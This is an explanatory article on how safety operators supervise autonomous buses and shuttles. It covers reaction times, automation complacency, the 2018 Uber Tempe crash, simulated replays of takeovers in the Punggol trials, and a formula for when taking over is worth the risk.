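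Slowing gently is better when the operator is unsure and nobody is in the path. It keeps passengers on their feet and gives the driver behind time to respond, and the operator can still brake harder if the danger turns out to be real. But the operator has to start early, because a vehicle at 27 km/h travels 7.5 m every second. On a vehicle like the one in Gothenburg, the operator should also take full control first, or the software may turn a gentle slowdown into a hard stop.

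Steering makes sense when braking can't remove the danger, for example when another vehicle is coming towards a bus that has already stopped, but only if the operator or the system knows there is clear space to steer into. On 9 November 2026, a bus in the Japanese resort of Kinosaki Onsen met a large oncoming truck, much as the Gothenburg bus had met the tour bus. The Kinosaki bus steered left and scraped along a stone wall, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. None of the eight people on board was hurt, but more than three weeks later it was still unclear when the trial would resume (Ziegler, 2026, *Japanischer Thermalbadort muss nach Unfall Testbetrieb mit selbstfahrendem Bus auf unbestimmte Zeit*). If no vehicle was close behind, slowing to a stop and letting the truck pass would probably have been safer.

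A human at the wheel can make a worse choice. In April 2026 an operator in the Japanese village of Yahiko switched a bus to manual driving, and it mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians. A draft review named insufficient training in manual intervention among the causes, according to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*. Braking in a straight line keeps the vehicle roughly where other people expect it to be.

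Tram tracks and level crossings are bad places to stop, so an operator there may need the accelerator more than the brake. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis, whose findings MLIT reproduces, says that some trial incidents happened partly because training had forbidden drivers to use controls such as the accelerator. It advises companies not to teach such restrictions.

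In the second before a collision, operators can't work out how dangerous a hard stop would be, so they need to keep track beforehand of what is behind them and whether anyone on board is standing. On a street with trams, that means checking their mirrors regularly. A company can make the decision easier by keeping passengers seated and belted, or by running the bus on streets where vehicles behind have room to stop.

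## How quickly can a supervising person respond?

An alert safety operator usually takes about a second to act on an alarm. People in driving simulators, many of them busy with something else, take two to three seconds on average. When no alarm sounds, the response can take far longer, because the operator first has to notice the problem. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator of an Uber test car looked up about one second before it hit and killed a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

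### From the first sign to the brakes

If a shuttle fails to slow for someone on a crossing, the operator has to notice, understand that the system has not reacted to the person, decide whether to brake or steer, and move a hand or foot to the control. The brakes then take a moment to build up force.

Noticing a failure can be the slowest part of the response, because a shuttle that will brake late looks at first like one that won't brake at all. How long the movement takes depends on where the operator's hands and feet are. A foot hovering over the pedal has a few centimetres to travel, while a standing attendant may have to reach for a button on the wall.

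At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the distance covered during a response time $t$ comes on top of the braking distance:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes hard braking at 5 m/s² and leaves out the brakes' build-up time. The lower speed, 25 km/h, is typical of small shuttles with no steering wheel, according to *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022). MultiCAV's minibus reached the higher speed, 64 km/h (40 mph), on its way to Didcot.

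| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 1 s | 6.9 m | 4.8 m | 11.8 m |
| 25 km/h | 3 s | 20.8 m | 4.8 m | 25.7 m |
| 64 km/h | 1 s | 17.8 m | 31.6 m | 49.4 m |
| 64 km/h | 3 s | 53.3 m | 31.6 m | 84.9 m |

A slow shuttle travels farther while the operator responds than while it brakes. Suppose a person is standing just far enough away for the shuttle to stop in time if the operator responds in one second. If the operator takes three seconds instead, the shuttle reaches that person before the operator touches the brakes, at both speeds in the table.

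A company can use the same calculation to decide where to place the cues on its rule card. If the lamp post marking where to brake is less than 26 m from the crossing, an operator who takes three seconds to respond at 25 km/h will not stop in time. Gentle braking needs a much earlier cue. At 1.3 m/s², roughly what an unsupported standing passenger can take, braking from 64 km/h takes 122 m, not counting the distance travelled while the operator responds.

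### How fast people respond to an alarm

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments on ordinary drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Takeover time was measured from a takeover request or a critical event, such as a stationary car in the lane ahead, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

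The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread reflects how much time people had to take over. Participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who got a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. People with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into the seat before taking over, so a slow average doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't have responded faster. In the urgent conditions, which are closer to a safety operator's emergency, the average was 2.25 seconds.

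Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the response time, while looking at something the driver did not have to hold added only 0.29 seconds. In a separate experiment, some of the same researchers found that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the alarm, which may be one reason for the difference. Age had no consistent effect.

Practice made participants faster, by one second between their first takeover and their second. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from people who had just practised. An operator facing a first real emergency after months of quiet trips lacks that recent practice.

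A trained operator might still respond faster than these averages. Zhang and colleagues left out studies in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel, and many of the participants they did include were reading, typing or watching something when the alarm sounded. On the other hand, the averages leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports of tests on California's public roads from September 2014 to November 2015, when companies drove about 460,000 miles in autonomous mode. Google reported exact reaction times for 165 system failures and Mercedes-Benz for 487. The average was about 0.83 seconds at both companies.

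The average of 0.83 seconds is the best available figure for working test drivers, who had trained for the job and were supposed to be watching the road. But the standard deviation was 0.82 seconds, about as large as the average. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, as reaction times commonly do, about one response in 40 would have taken longer than three seconds. If a company designs a route around the average, its operators will often take longer to respond than the design assumes, sometimes much longer.

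A fast takeover can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people given little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### Why these times don't apply to silent faults

Dixit and colleagues point out that their reaction times exclude the time needed to perceive the problem, because California measures reaction time from when the vehicle alerts the driver. When a driver takes over without an alert, noticing the problem and deciding whether to act may take up most of the response time.

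When researchers compared responses with and without a takeover alarm in the same experiment, participants responded 0.58 seconds faster on average with the alarm. Across the meta-analysis as a whole, however, the 34 averages from conditions without an alarm had a mean of 2.40 seconds, against 2.75 seconds for those with one. These two groups are not directly comparable, because the experiments without alarms tended to use Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road, while the others often gave participants something else to do.

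Even the experiments without alarms used a hazard with a clear beginning, because the researchers needed a point from which to measure response time. A real fault may have no obvious beginning. When the German test van's position estimate drifted by two metres, or when the MultiCAV minibus ran a little too close to the kerb, the operator had to decide when a small error had become a fault.

An operator may also miss the fault completely. Suppose an operator notices nine in ten silent faults and responds to 97% of those within three seconds. The overall success rate is 87%, and most of the failures come from not noticing, so a shorter takeover time would barely help. An average takeover time that counts only the people who took over leaves out these missed faults.

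### Few studies have measured working operators

Studies of professional drivers tend to examine trust and workload, not response times. MultiCAV's operators reported no difficulty concentrating, but nobody timed their takeovers.

Mikael Johansson and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studied bus drivers using a system that steers the bus up to the kerb at a stop. The drivers liked the system and came to trust it, and video showed them holding the steering wheel "less and less", as Johansson told Volvo Buses, which makes the system. The study is useful because the researchers could compare what drivers said with what they did, but it covers only a driver-assistance feature at bus stops, where drivers expect to take over again within seconds.

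Recent work has not established how quickly a supervising person can respond. A follow-up in 2024 and 2025, *Naturalistic Evaluation of a Narrow Navigation System*, examined how drivers' and passengers' acceptance of the same system developed in everyday service. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, published in January 2025, used data from a real automated shuttle to study how disengagements affected its speed.

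A trial company could use its vehicles' records to measure how quickly operators respond without a prompt. An analyst would first mark when a hazard became visible from the operator's seat, without knowing when the operator responded, and then compare the two times. If the analyst also searched the trips on which nobody took over, the results would include hazards that operators missed.

### Attention falls, trust grows

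Even a rested, conscientious person can stop noticing things. Flower and colleagues cite 2008 research by Warm and others that found attention drops after 15 minutes of monitoring. Runs on MultiCAV's first route were shorter than that, and operators had a few minutes' break after each one. Besides taking over frequently, they had to press an icon on a screen at crossings.

These interruptions may have helped the operators stay alert, and Flower and colleagues suggest that the system's limitations made the operators perform better than they would have with a perfect vehicle. If so, operators who were confident that they could concentrate for longer than two hours on this bus might not be able to do so a year later, on the same route, with better software that needed their help less often.

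Keeping operators mentally engaged may not be enough to prevent slower reactions. Martelaro and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Funkhouser and Drews in which people reacted more slowly the longer they had been away from driving, whether or not they were mentally engaged. This suggests that driving a short stretch manually may help an operator more than a conversation or a quiz.

People who supervise a reliable machine gradually come to trust it too much and check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. According to the NTSB, studies have found it in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

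California's data may show growing complacency among test drivers. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times increased with the number of autonomous miles driven, which they attribute to growing trust. However, they did not measure trust, and reaction times could also have increased because the later failures were less urgent or because different people were driving.

An operator who relaxes as the software improves is responding sensibly to the evidence, because the vehicle has become less likely to fail in the next minute. But the operator is on board to catch the remaining failures, and spotting one still takes as much attention as it did in the first week.

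Fatigue depends on sleep, working hours and time of day. It makes inattention worse, but well-rested operators can also fail to watch the road. The operator in Tempe had started her shift about two and a half hours before the crash and had spent about 45 minutes of that time driving or supervising the car. Investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The speed limit there was 45 mph.

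| Seconds before impact | Operator | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Looks down towards her phone | Has not yet detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 | Looking down | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Looking down | Lidar classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Looking down | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
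| 2.6 | Looking down | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Looking down | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Looking down | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the path; steering around is no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Looks up | Still suppressing braking |
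| 0.2 | Looking at the road | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Turns the wheel | Disengages; the car is doing 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Brakes | Already disengaged |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without determining where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that.

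Uber's engineers had added the suppression to prevent violent braking for hazards that weren't there. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

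If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the pause, the system would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact.

Another weakness in this design, besides the one-second pause, was its limit on how quickly braking could increase. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the system had started braking at once under these limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. To save her, it needed to recognise the danger earlier or brake much harder.

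The Volvo's own emergency braking could probably have prevented the crash or reduced the impact. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate track test in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy with a bicycle or slow down substantially. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the interference problem and left the Volvo system on.

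### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start braking. The two-second estimate is based on the operator being able to see her only after the car had left a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 m) before the impact. The four-second estimate is measured from the system's first detection.

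This estimate looks slightly cautious. The investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. Calculating from the distances gives the operator about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds to react. On either calculation, an operator who was watching the road and needed one second to react would have stopped in time, but one who needed three would have had to see her soon after the radar detected her.

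When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 m from Herzberg and needed about 20 m to stop. Full braking at that instant would not quite have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact far slower. She first acted about one second after looking up and reached the brake about 0.7 seconds later. These reaction times are ordinary, and the problem was that she had been looking away from the road for the five seconds before she looked up.

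Responding well to an alarm is poor evidence that an operator has been paying attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. A television show was already streaming on her account, and it continued until after the crash. An assessor who saw only that takeover might have concluded that she was supervising the car adequately.

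Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. Video showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

A person in the driver's seat would probably have seen Herzberg much earlier than she becomes visible in the car's forward-facing video, where she seems to appear from darkness about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video, and a police officer driving the test car could see another officer standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 m) away.

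### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to check the car's planned path and note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat and installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. The company told the NTSB that having one person per car let it put more test vehicles on the road.

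Lack of training or experience does not explain the crash. Vasquez first trained for the second seat, then began working alone on 25 October 2017. Her training lasted three weeks, and she had completed the Tempe loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her, and it rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and could dismiss them for using a phone. Cameras in the cars faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

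Those 18 cases were a warning about the supervision system as well as the individuals. Uber had found them through only occasional checks, so it had good reason to suspect that regular checks would find more. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager that might have asked for regular checks.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. The agency called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is a persuasive general explanation but does not excuse Vasquez for streaming a show.

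Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

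The law journal article describes the car as Level 3 and questions whether anyone can respond instantly to a hazard. According to the NTSB, Uber intended a Level 4 system. Whatever its level, the car was a prototype, so Vasquez had to watch the road throughout. She did not need to respond instantly, because the road ahead had been visible for several seconds.

### Which countermeasures would have helped?

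When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, it limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a required break after two. The previous maximum was ten hours, with a required break after four and a half. Shorter shifts are a reasonable way to reduce fatigue, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened after 39 minutes on public roads.

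If attention starts to fall after about 15 minutes, an operator needs a change of activity several times an hour. A company could plan a short stretch of manual driving on every loop, which would also reduce the time the operator spends away from the driving task. This would reduce the distance driven autonomously and add handovers, each with a small risk. The schedule would be worth testing before anyone made it a rule.

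Uber also brought back the second operator. A colleague in the passenger seat would very likely have noticed a television show playing on a phone, and Vasquez would have been less likely to start one. The benefit of an extra lookout is less certain. The second operator often looked at a laptop before the change and still enters notes on the tablet. Two people who have watched the same reliable car for months may also both have stopped expecting it to fail. The crash supports having two people on board, but nobody has used it to measure how many hazards a second person catches.

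Uber's new system uses cameras to track the operator's gaze. If the operator looks away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. Vasquez began her last downward glance six seconds before the impact. A chime after two seconds would have left her four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough. A chime after three seconds might have been early enough if she had looked up and braked quickly, but one after five seconds would have been too late.

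A very short threshold would also trigger the chime when operators look at mirrors, screens and passengers, and they will learn to ignore it if it sounds constantly. The report sent to the supervisor may matter more than the chime. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came about 23 minutes before the crash, so somebody reviewing alerts as they arrived could have told her to stop the car.

A camera can't detect when an operator is looking at the road but thinking about something else, so companies shouldn't treat a clean gaze record as proof of attention. They would do better to compare it with how the operator performs when a trainer introduces an unannounced fault on a closed track.

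Keeping phones out of reach is cheaper than any of this. Uber already had this rule, so any improvement would come from enforcing it, for example by having operators lock their phones away before each trip. The company's own tablet also distracted operators. Tapping it once or twice is quick, but it takes the operator's eyes off the road, often just after the car has done something odd. Operators could record such events by voice or wait until the next stop to enter them.

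Some driving instructors ask learners to describe hazards aloud as they drive, and a trial company could ask operators to do the same. An operator might say "cyclist on the left, shuttle slowing", which requires looking at both the cyclist and the shuttle's response. A colleague listening in would notice a long silence. But speaking takes effort, and an operator who describes every parked car for two hours may end up speaking by rote. If Funkhouser and Drews are right that mental engagement doesn't stop reaction times from growing, commentary may help operators notice hazards without helping them take over any faster.

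No published study seems to have tested spoken commentary with safety operators. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on a closed track. Each operator would supervise some long runs in silence and others while commenting, in random order, with a few unannounced faults spread across both. The researchers would need to count missed faults and unnecessary takeovers as well as time the responses, because operators who talk constantly about hazards might start seeing them where there are none.

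## How is a takeover judged afterwards against what the vehicle would have done?

When an operator takes control, nobody can see what the vehicle would have done next, so engineers judging the takeover have to estimate it, usually by replaying the incident on a computer. After the Punggol collision of 17 January 2026, the estimate was that the vehicle would have done better than the operator. LTA's review of the near miss on 5 November was still open on 4 December.

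### The collision on Edgedale Plains

At about 3.10pm on 17 January, a ComfortDelGro vehicle was driving itself along Edgedale Plains with an operator and no passengers. Its road tests had begun on 15 December, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro self-driving vehicle collides with road divider in Punggol; no one injured* (2026). The vehicle detected an object and began changing lanes. The operator saw no obvious reason for this and took over the steering, which ended autonomous mode. The operator could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider. No one was injured.

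The day after the Punggol accident, ComfortDelGro said that the vehicle had detected "a small object on the road". Eleven days later, LTA said that the object was not on the road, but that the vehicle had "correctly" changed lanes as a precaution. CNA's *Punggol self-driving car accident a result of manual intervention* reports both accounts, and neither identifies the object.

The object's position affects how reasonable the takeover seems. If the object was on the road, the operator missed something that most drivers would have steered around. If it was off the road, an attentive operator could have looked ahead, seen a clear lane and concluded that the vehicle was malfunctioning. LTA's correction makes the operator's suspicion easier to understand. It also raises the question of why the vehicle needed to change lanes, which is hard to answer without knowing how close the object was to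 the lane.

LTA said that in a simulation the vehicle "would likely have completed the manoeuvre safely". The Straits Times' *Punggol self-driving vehicle’s collision due to human intervention* omits the word "likely", which makes the safe outcome sound certain. The difference matters because "likely" could mean six runs in ten or 99 in 100. LTA did not say how many runs there were or who carried them out.

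Three associations of drivers and transport workers responded to the collision by saying that trials must give staff enough time to learn the systems they operate. In the Ministry of Transport's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting minister, Jeffrey Siow, also stressed that safety officers need to get used to how the vehicles behave. Both responses attribute the collision partly to inexperience, which seems fair after barely a month of road tests.

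### The near miss on Punggol Field Walk

At about 8.11am on 5 November, a Grab shuttle testing a new route began to turn left when its light turned green, while a woman and a girl stood at a pedestrian crossing on Punggol Field Walk. A few seconds later, the girl stepped off the kerb. The shuttle braked and steered slightly right, away from her. The operator braked harder and steered further right, and the shuttle passed in front of her without touching her.

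*AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) describes a video in which the lights are green for both the shuttle and the pedestrians, a woman and a girl. The girl stops as the shuttle drives past, and the woman pulls her away. Faris Kamsani, a minibus driver who was behind the shuttle, described the incident to Stomp, whose article *Autonomous shuttle nearly collides with girl in Punggol, Grab reviewing incident* reported that the shuttle had seemingly failed to detect the girl. LTA's preliminary data showed that the shuttle had detected both pedestrians and was tracking them continuously.

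Good detection doesn't show that the shuttle gave way properly. It could have tracked the girl accurately and still wrongly predicted that she would stay on the kerb, because she had been standing still for some time.

LTA's two accounts differ slightly on timing. On 6 November, it said that the vehicle started braking and steering and that the operator then took over. In the December account, as reported in The Straits Times' *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026), the operator acted "at the same time". If the shuttle braked alone for even half a second, the logs contain part of its own response. If the two acted together, engineers have to simulate almost all of that response.

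A finding that the shuttle would have missed the girl wouldn't show that it drove acceptably, because a human driver who passes just in front of a child on a crossing has driven badly. LTA said it would review whether the shuttle's response to such situations should change.

### Replaying an incident without the takeover

A counterfactual simulation has five steps.

1. Recover the logs. Engineers need the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, its sensor recordings, the software's messages and the operator's inputs. LTA requires trial companies to submit black-box data every day, according to the motoring magazine AA Highway's *Hands off the wheel*.
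2. Rebuild the scene, including the road layout, the traffic signals and the movements of everyone nearby.
3. Remove the takeover. The replay has to begin before the operator's first input, which may come earlier than the logged change to manual mode.
4. Run the driving software from that point, using the version that was on the vehicle at the time, and calculate how the vehicle would have moved.
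5. Vary what other people might have done in response, and repeat.

A replay can easily start too late. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers in Level 2 cars on ordinary roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. Starting the replay at the logged disengagement would therefore attribute some of the driver's braking to the software.

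Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, describes its method in detail in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with operators on board. To judge what the car would have done without the takeover, Waymo replayed the seconds after each disengagement with the software in use at the time. A newer version would have made the results look better than they were, because engineers had used those same disengagements to improve it.

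Waymo's engineers first leave everyone else on their recorded paths and check whether the simulated car overlaps anybody. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision would have happened. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator can tell that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives into it, because its recorded driver had no reason to brake.

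Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of a driver who takes a certain time to react and can brake or swerve only so hard. It calibrates these models with data from real collisions and near-collisions. If the vehicles still collide, the engineers estimate the severity of the impact from its speed, its angle and what the car hits.

The replay ended without contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements and with contact in 27. In two real collisions that followed a takeover, the replay was moderately worse than what had happened. In four of the 27 cases, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when somebody tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, and the two vehicles collided in the replay, so the takeover had probably prevented a crash.

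### What can go wrong in a replay

The result depends heavily on how engineers expect other people to behave. In one of Waymo's simulated crashes, a driver was coming the wrong way down the car's lane at night. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the wrong-way driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

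Waymo (2020) acknowledges in an overview of its safety methods that estimating what pedestrians and cyclists would do adds further uncertainty. On Punggol Field Walk, the girl halted in front of a shuttle that was slowing partly because of the operator. If it had slowed less, she might have halted sooner, or she might have taken another step before noticing. Engineers should simulate both possibilities, and a third in which she keeps walking. If the shuttle misses her only in the runs where she stops, her stopping prevented the collision rather than the software.

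*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a simpler method that keeps the other vehicle on a fixed path. It grades each run by a form of *time to collision*, the time until impact if both parties carry on as they are. A run that falls to half a second or less without contact counts as a near-crash, and one that stays above two seconds counts as risk-free. A scale like this would suit the November incident better than a yes-or-no check for contact, but the fixed path would not suit it, because the girl reacted.

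Sensor data are another weak point because the recordings come from the path the vehicle actually took. Once the simulated vehicle takes a different path, engineers have to work out what its cameras and lidar would have picked up along it. The error is small if the two paths stay close together for a few seconds. It could be larger in the January case, where the vehicle was changing lanes because of an object of borderline relevance, and a slightly different view might have changed how the software classified that object.

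Some faults may not appear in a replay. In the tests by Seegert and colleagues, the German van twice lost the link between its software and the vehicle. An engineer who reran only the driving software on an office computer could get a good turn, because the simulation doesn't include the cable or connection that failed on the road.

Engineers can check the simulation's physics more easily. Waymo uses a closed course to confirm that its cars brake as hard in reality as in simulation. The company also argues that replaying only the moments around a takeover is more credible than simulating whole trips, since the real software did the rest of the driving on real roads. This is a good argument for short replays, but it weakens as the simulated period gets longer.

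### Who runs the simulation?

Usually the developer does, because it has the software and knows how to read the logs. It also has an interest in the answer.

A collision in California in 2018 closely resembles the January one. *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), by Waymo's chief executive, describes how a car on the left of a Waymo vehicle in Mountain View moved abruptly towards its lane. The test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right, without seeing that a motorcyclist had just moved there to pass. The Waymo vehicle's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider. In Waymo's own simulation, its system would have slowed down and moved slightly within its lane, avoiding both the car and the motorcycle.

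This is plausible, since the system was tracking vehicles all around while the driver was looking ahead. But the same post presents the collision as the kind of accident that self-driving vehicles can prevent, and the company's own account was the only evidence readers had for the simulation.

LTA and ComfortDelGro reviewed the January collision jointly. A finding that the vehicle had behaved correctly favoured Pony.ai, ComfortDelGro's partner and the developer of the driving system, though the finding may still be correct. LTA could make such findings much easier to trust by choosing the variations itself and publishing how many ended in a collision. An outsider could check a result such as "no contact in 200 runs, with these assumptions about other traffic".

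### Four possible results

Once engineers have an estimate, they can place each case in a table.

| | Vehicle would have coped | Vehicle would not have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Operator took over | Unnecessary takeover: probably Edgedale Plains, January 2026 | Necessary takeover: probably Waymo's four right turns |
| Operator did not take over | Correct restraint: most of every ordinary trip | Missed takeover: Tempe, 2018 |

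When the operator doesn't take over, the vehicle's own behaviour is on record, so nobody needs to simulate it. Companies rarely review these periods, though, because uneventful driving doesn't generate a report.

The November takeover doesn't have a place in the table yet. It will go in the top row, on the left if the shuttle would have passed the girl safely and on the right if it would have hit her.

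A necessary takeover can still end badly if the operator acts too late, and an unnecessary one usually does no harm. The operator couldn't know at the time whether the takeover was necessary or how it would end, so those two facts can't show whether the decision was a good one.

### When is the risk of a takeover worth taking?

The decision depends on five quantities:

- $p$, the chance that the vehicle will fail if left alone
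- $s$, the chance that a takeover would prevent the resulting harm
- $H$, the size of that harm
- $r$, the chance that the takeover itself causes harm
- $h$, the size of the harm from the takeover

If the operator does nothing, the expected harm is $pH$. If the operator takes over, the vehicle's failure still does harm whenever the takeover doesn't work, and the takeover adds its own risk. The expected harm is then

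$$p(1-s)H + rh.$$

Taking over is better when this is less than $pH$, which simplifies to

$$psH > rh, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{rh}{sH}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is a threshold, and an operator should take over if the vehicle's chance of failing is above it. The formula simplifies by assuming that a takeover is equally risky whether or not the vehicle was about to fail.

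Suppose a vehicle changes lanes for no visible reason. Taking over mid-manoeuvre has a 10% chance of causing a collision, so $r = 0.1$. That collision would be as bad as the one the operator fears, so $h = H$. If a takeover would work 93% of the time, the threshold is $0.1/0.93$, or about 11%.

Now suppose a child steps onto a crossing and the operator can brake. Hard braking has a 5% chance of making a passenger fall, and hitting the child would be 100 times as bad as the fall. With the same 93% chance of success, the operator should brake if the chance that the shuttle won't is above about one in 1,900, so even a slight suspicion is enough.

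Delay raises both thresholds because it lowers $s$. The California reaction times from Dixit and colleagues, which averaged 0.83 seconds, give a rough idea of how fast $s$ falls, again assuming a log-normal distribution. In the table, "time left" is the time from when the operator starts to respond to the last moment when an input would still prevent the harm.

| Time left | Chance that the takeover works ($s$) | Threshold for steering during the lane change | Threshold for braking for the child |
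|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 93% | 11% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 s | 74% | 14% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.5 s | 42% | 24% | 1 in 800 |
| 0.25 s | 15% | 67% | 1 in 300 |

An operator who takes over with half a second left is less than half as likely to succeed as one who does so with two seconds left, so the evidence of a fault has to be more than twice as strong to make the takeover equally worthwhile. With about a fifth of a second left, the steering threshold reaches 100%, and steering is no longer worthwhile even if the vehicle is certain to fail. Delay probably also raises $r$, because late steering tends to be violent, so the true thresholds would climb faster than these.

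Braking for the child stays worthwhile throughout. The case for it is stronger than the table shows, because braking too late to prevent an impact still reduces its speed.

The harms and takeover risks here are invented. The California drivers were responding to an alert, so operators facing a silent fault would do worse. No operator could do this arithmetic in traffic, but a company can do it beforehand, with figures from its own closed-track tests, to decide whether each cue on its rule card should make the operator brake or only get ready.

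### Judging the decision apart from the result

The operator on Edgedale Plains had perhaps a second or two to decide from what was visible through the windscreen. By 29 January, LTA had the logs and the simulation, and knew that the vehicle had hit a divider. People tend to rate a decision as worse when they know it ended badly, so a reviewer who starts from the collision will probably judge the operator too harshly.

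The value of $p$ for judging the operator is the one a well-trained person in that seat would have estimated. In the fifth week of road tests, a vehicle started changing lanes for no obvious reason. It would have been reasonable for the operator to think there was a substantial chance of a fault, even though the simulation later suggested there was none. Steering was still a risky response, because the vehicle was already moving sideways near a divider. Slowing down gently would have been better, if the controls allowed it. LTA has not published the vehicle's speed, the distance to the divider or what was on the operator's screen, so nobody outside the review can say much more.

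If the simulation is right, the takeover caused the collision. The operator was not necessarily careless, though, and another operator with the same five weeks of experience might not have done better.

The operator's decision to brake in November looks right whatever the simulation shows. A child was in front of a moving shuttle, and braking a little harder had almost no downside. The extra steering is slightly harder to judge because it depends on whether the space to the right was clear. A reviewer might reasonably ask instead whether the operator could have acted earlier. Before the girl moved, the shuttle was already turning across a crossing where two people were visibly waiting at a green light.

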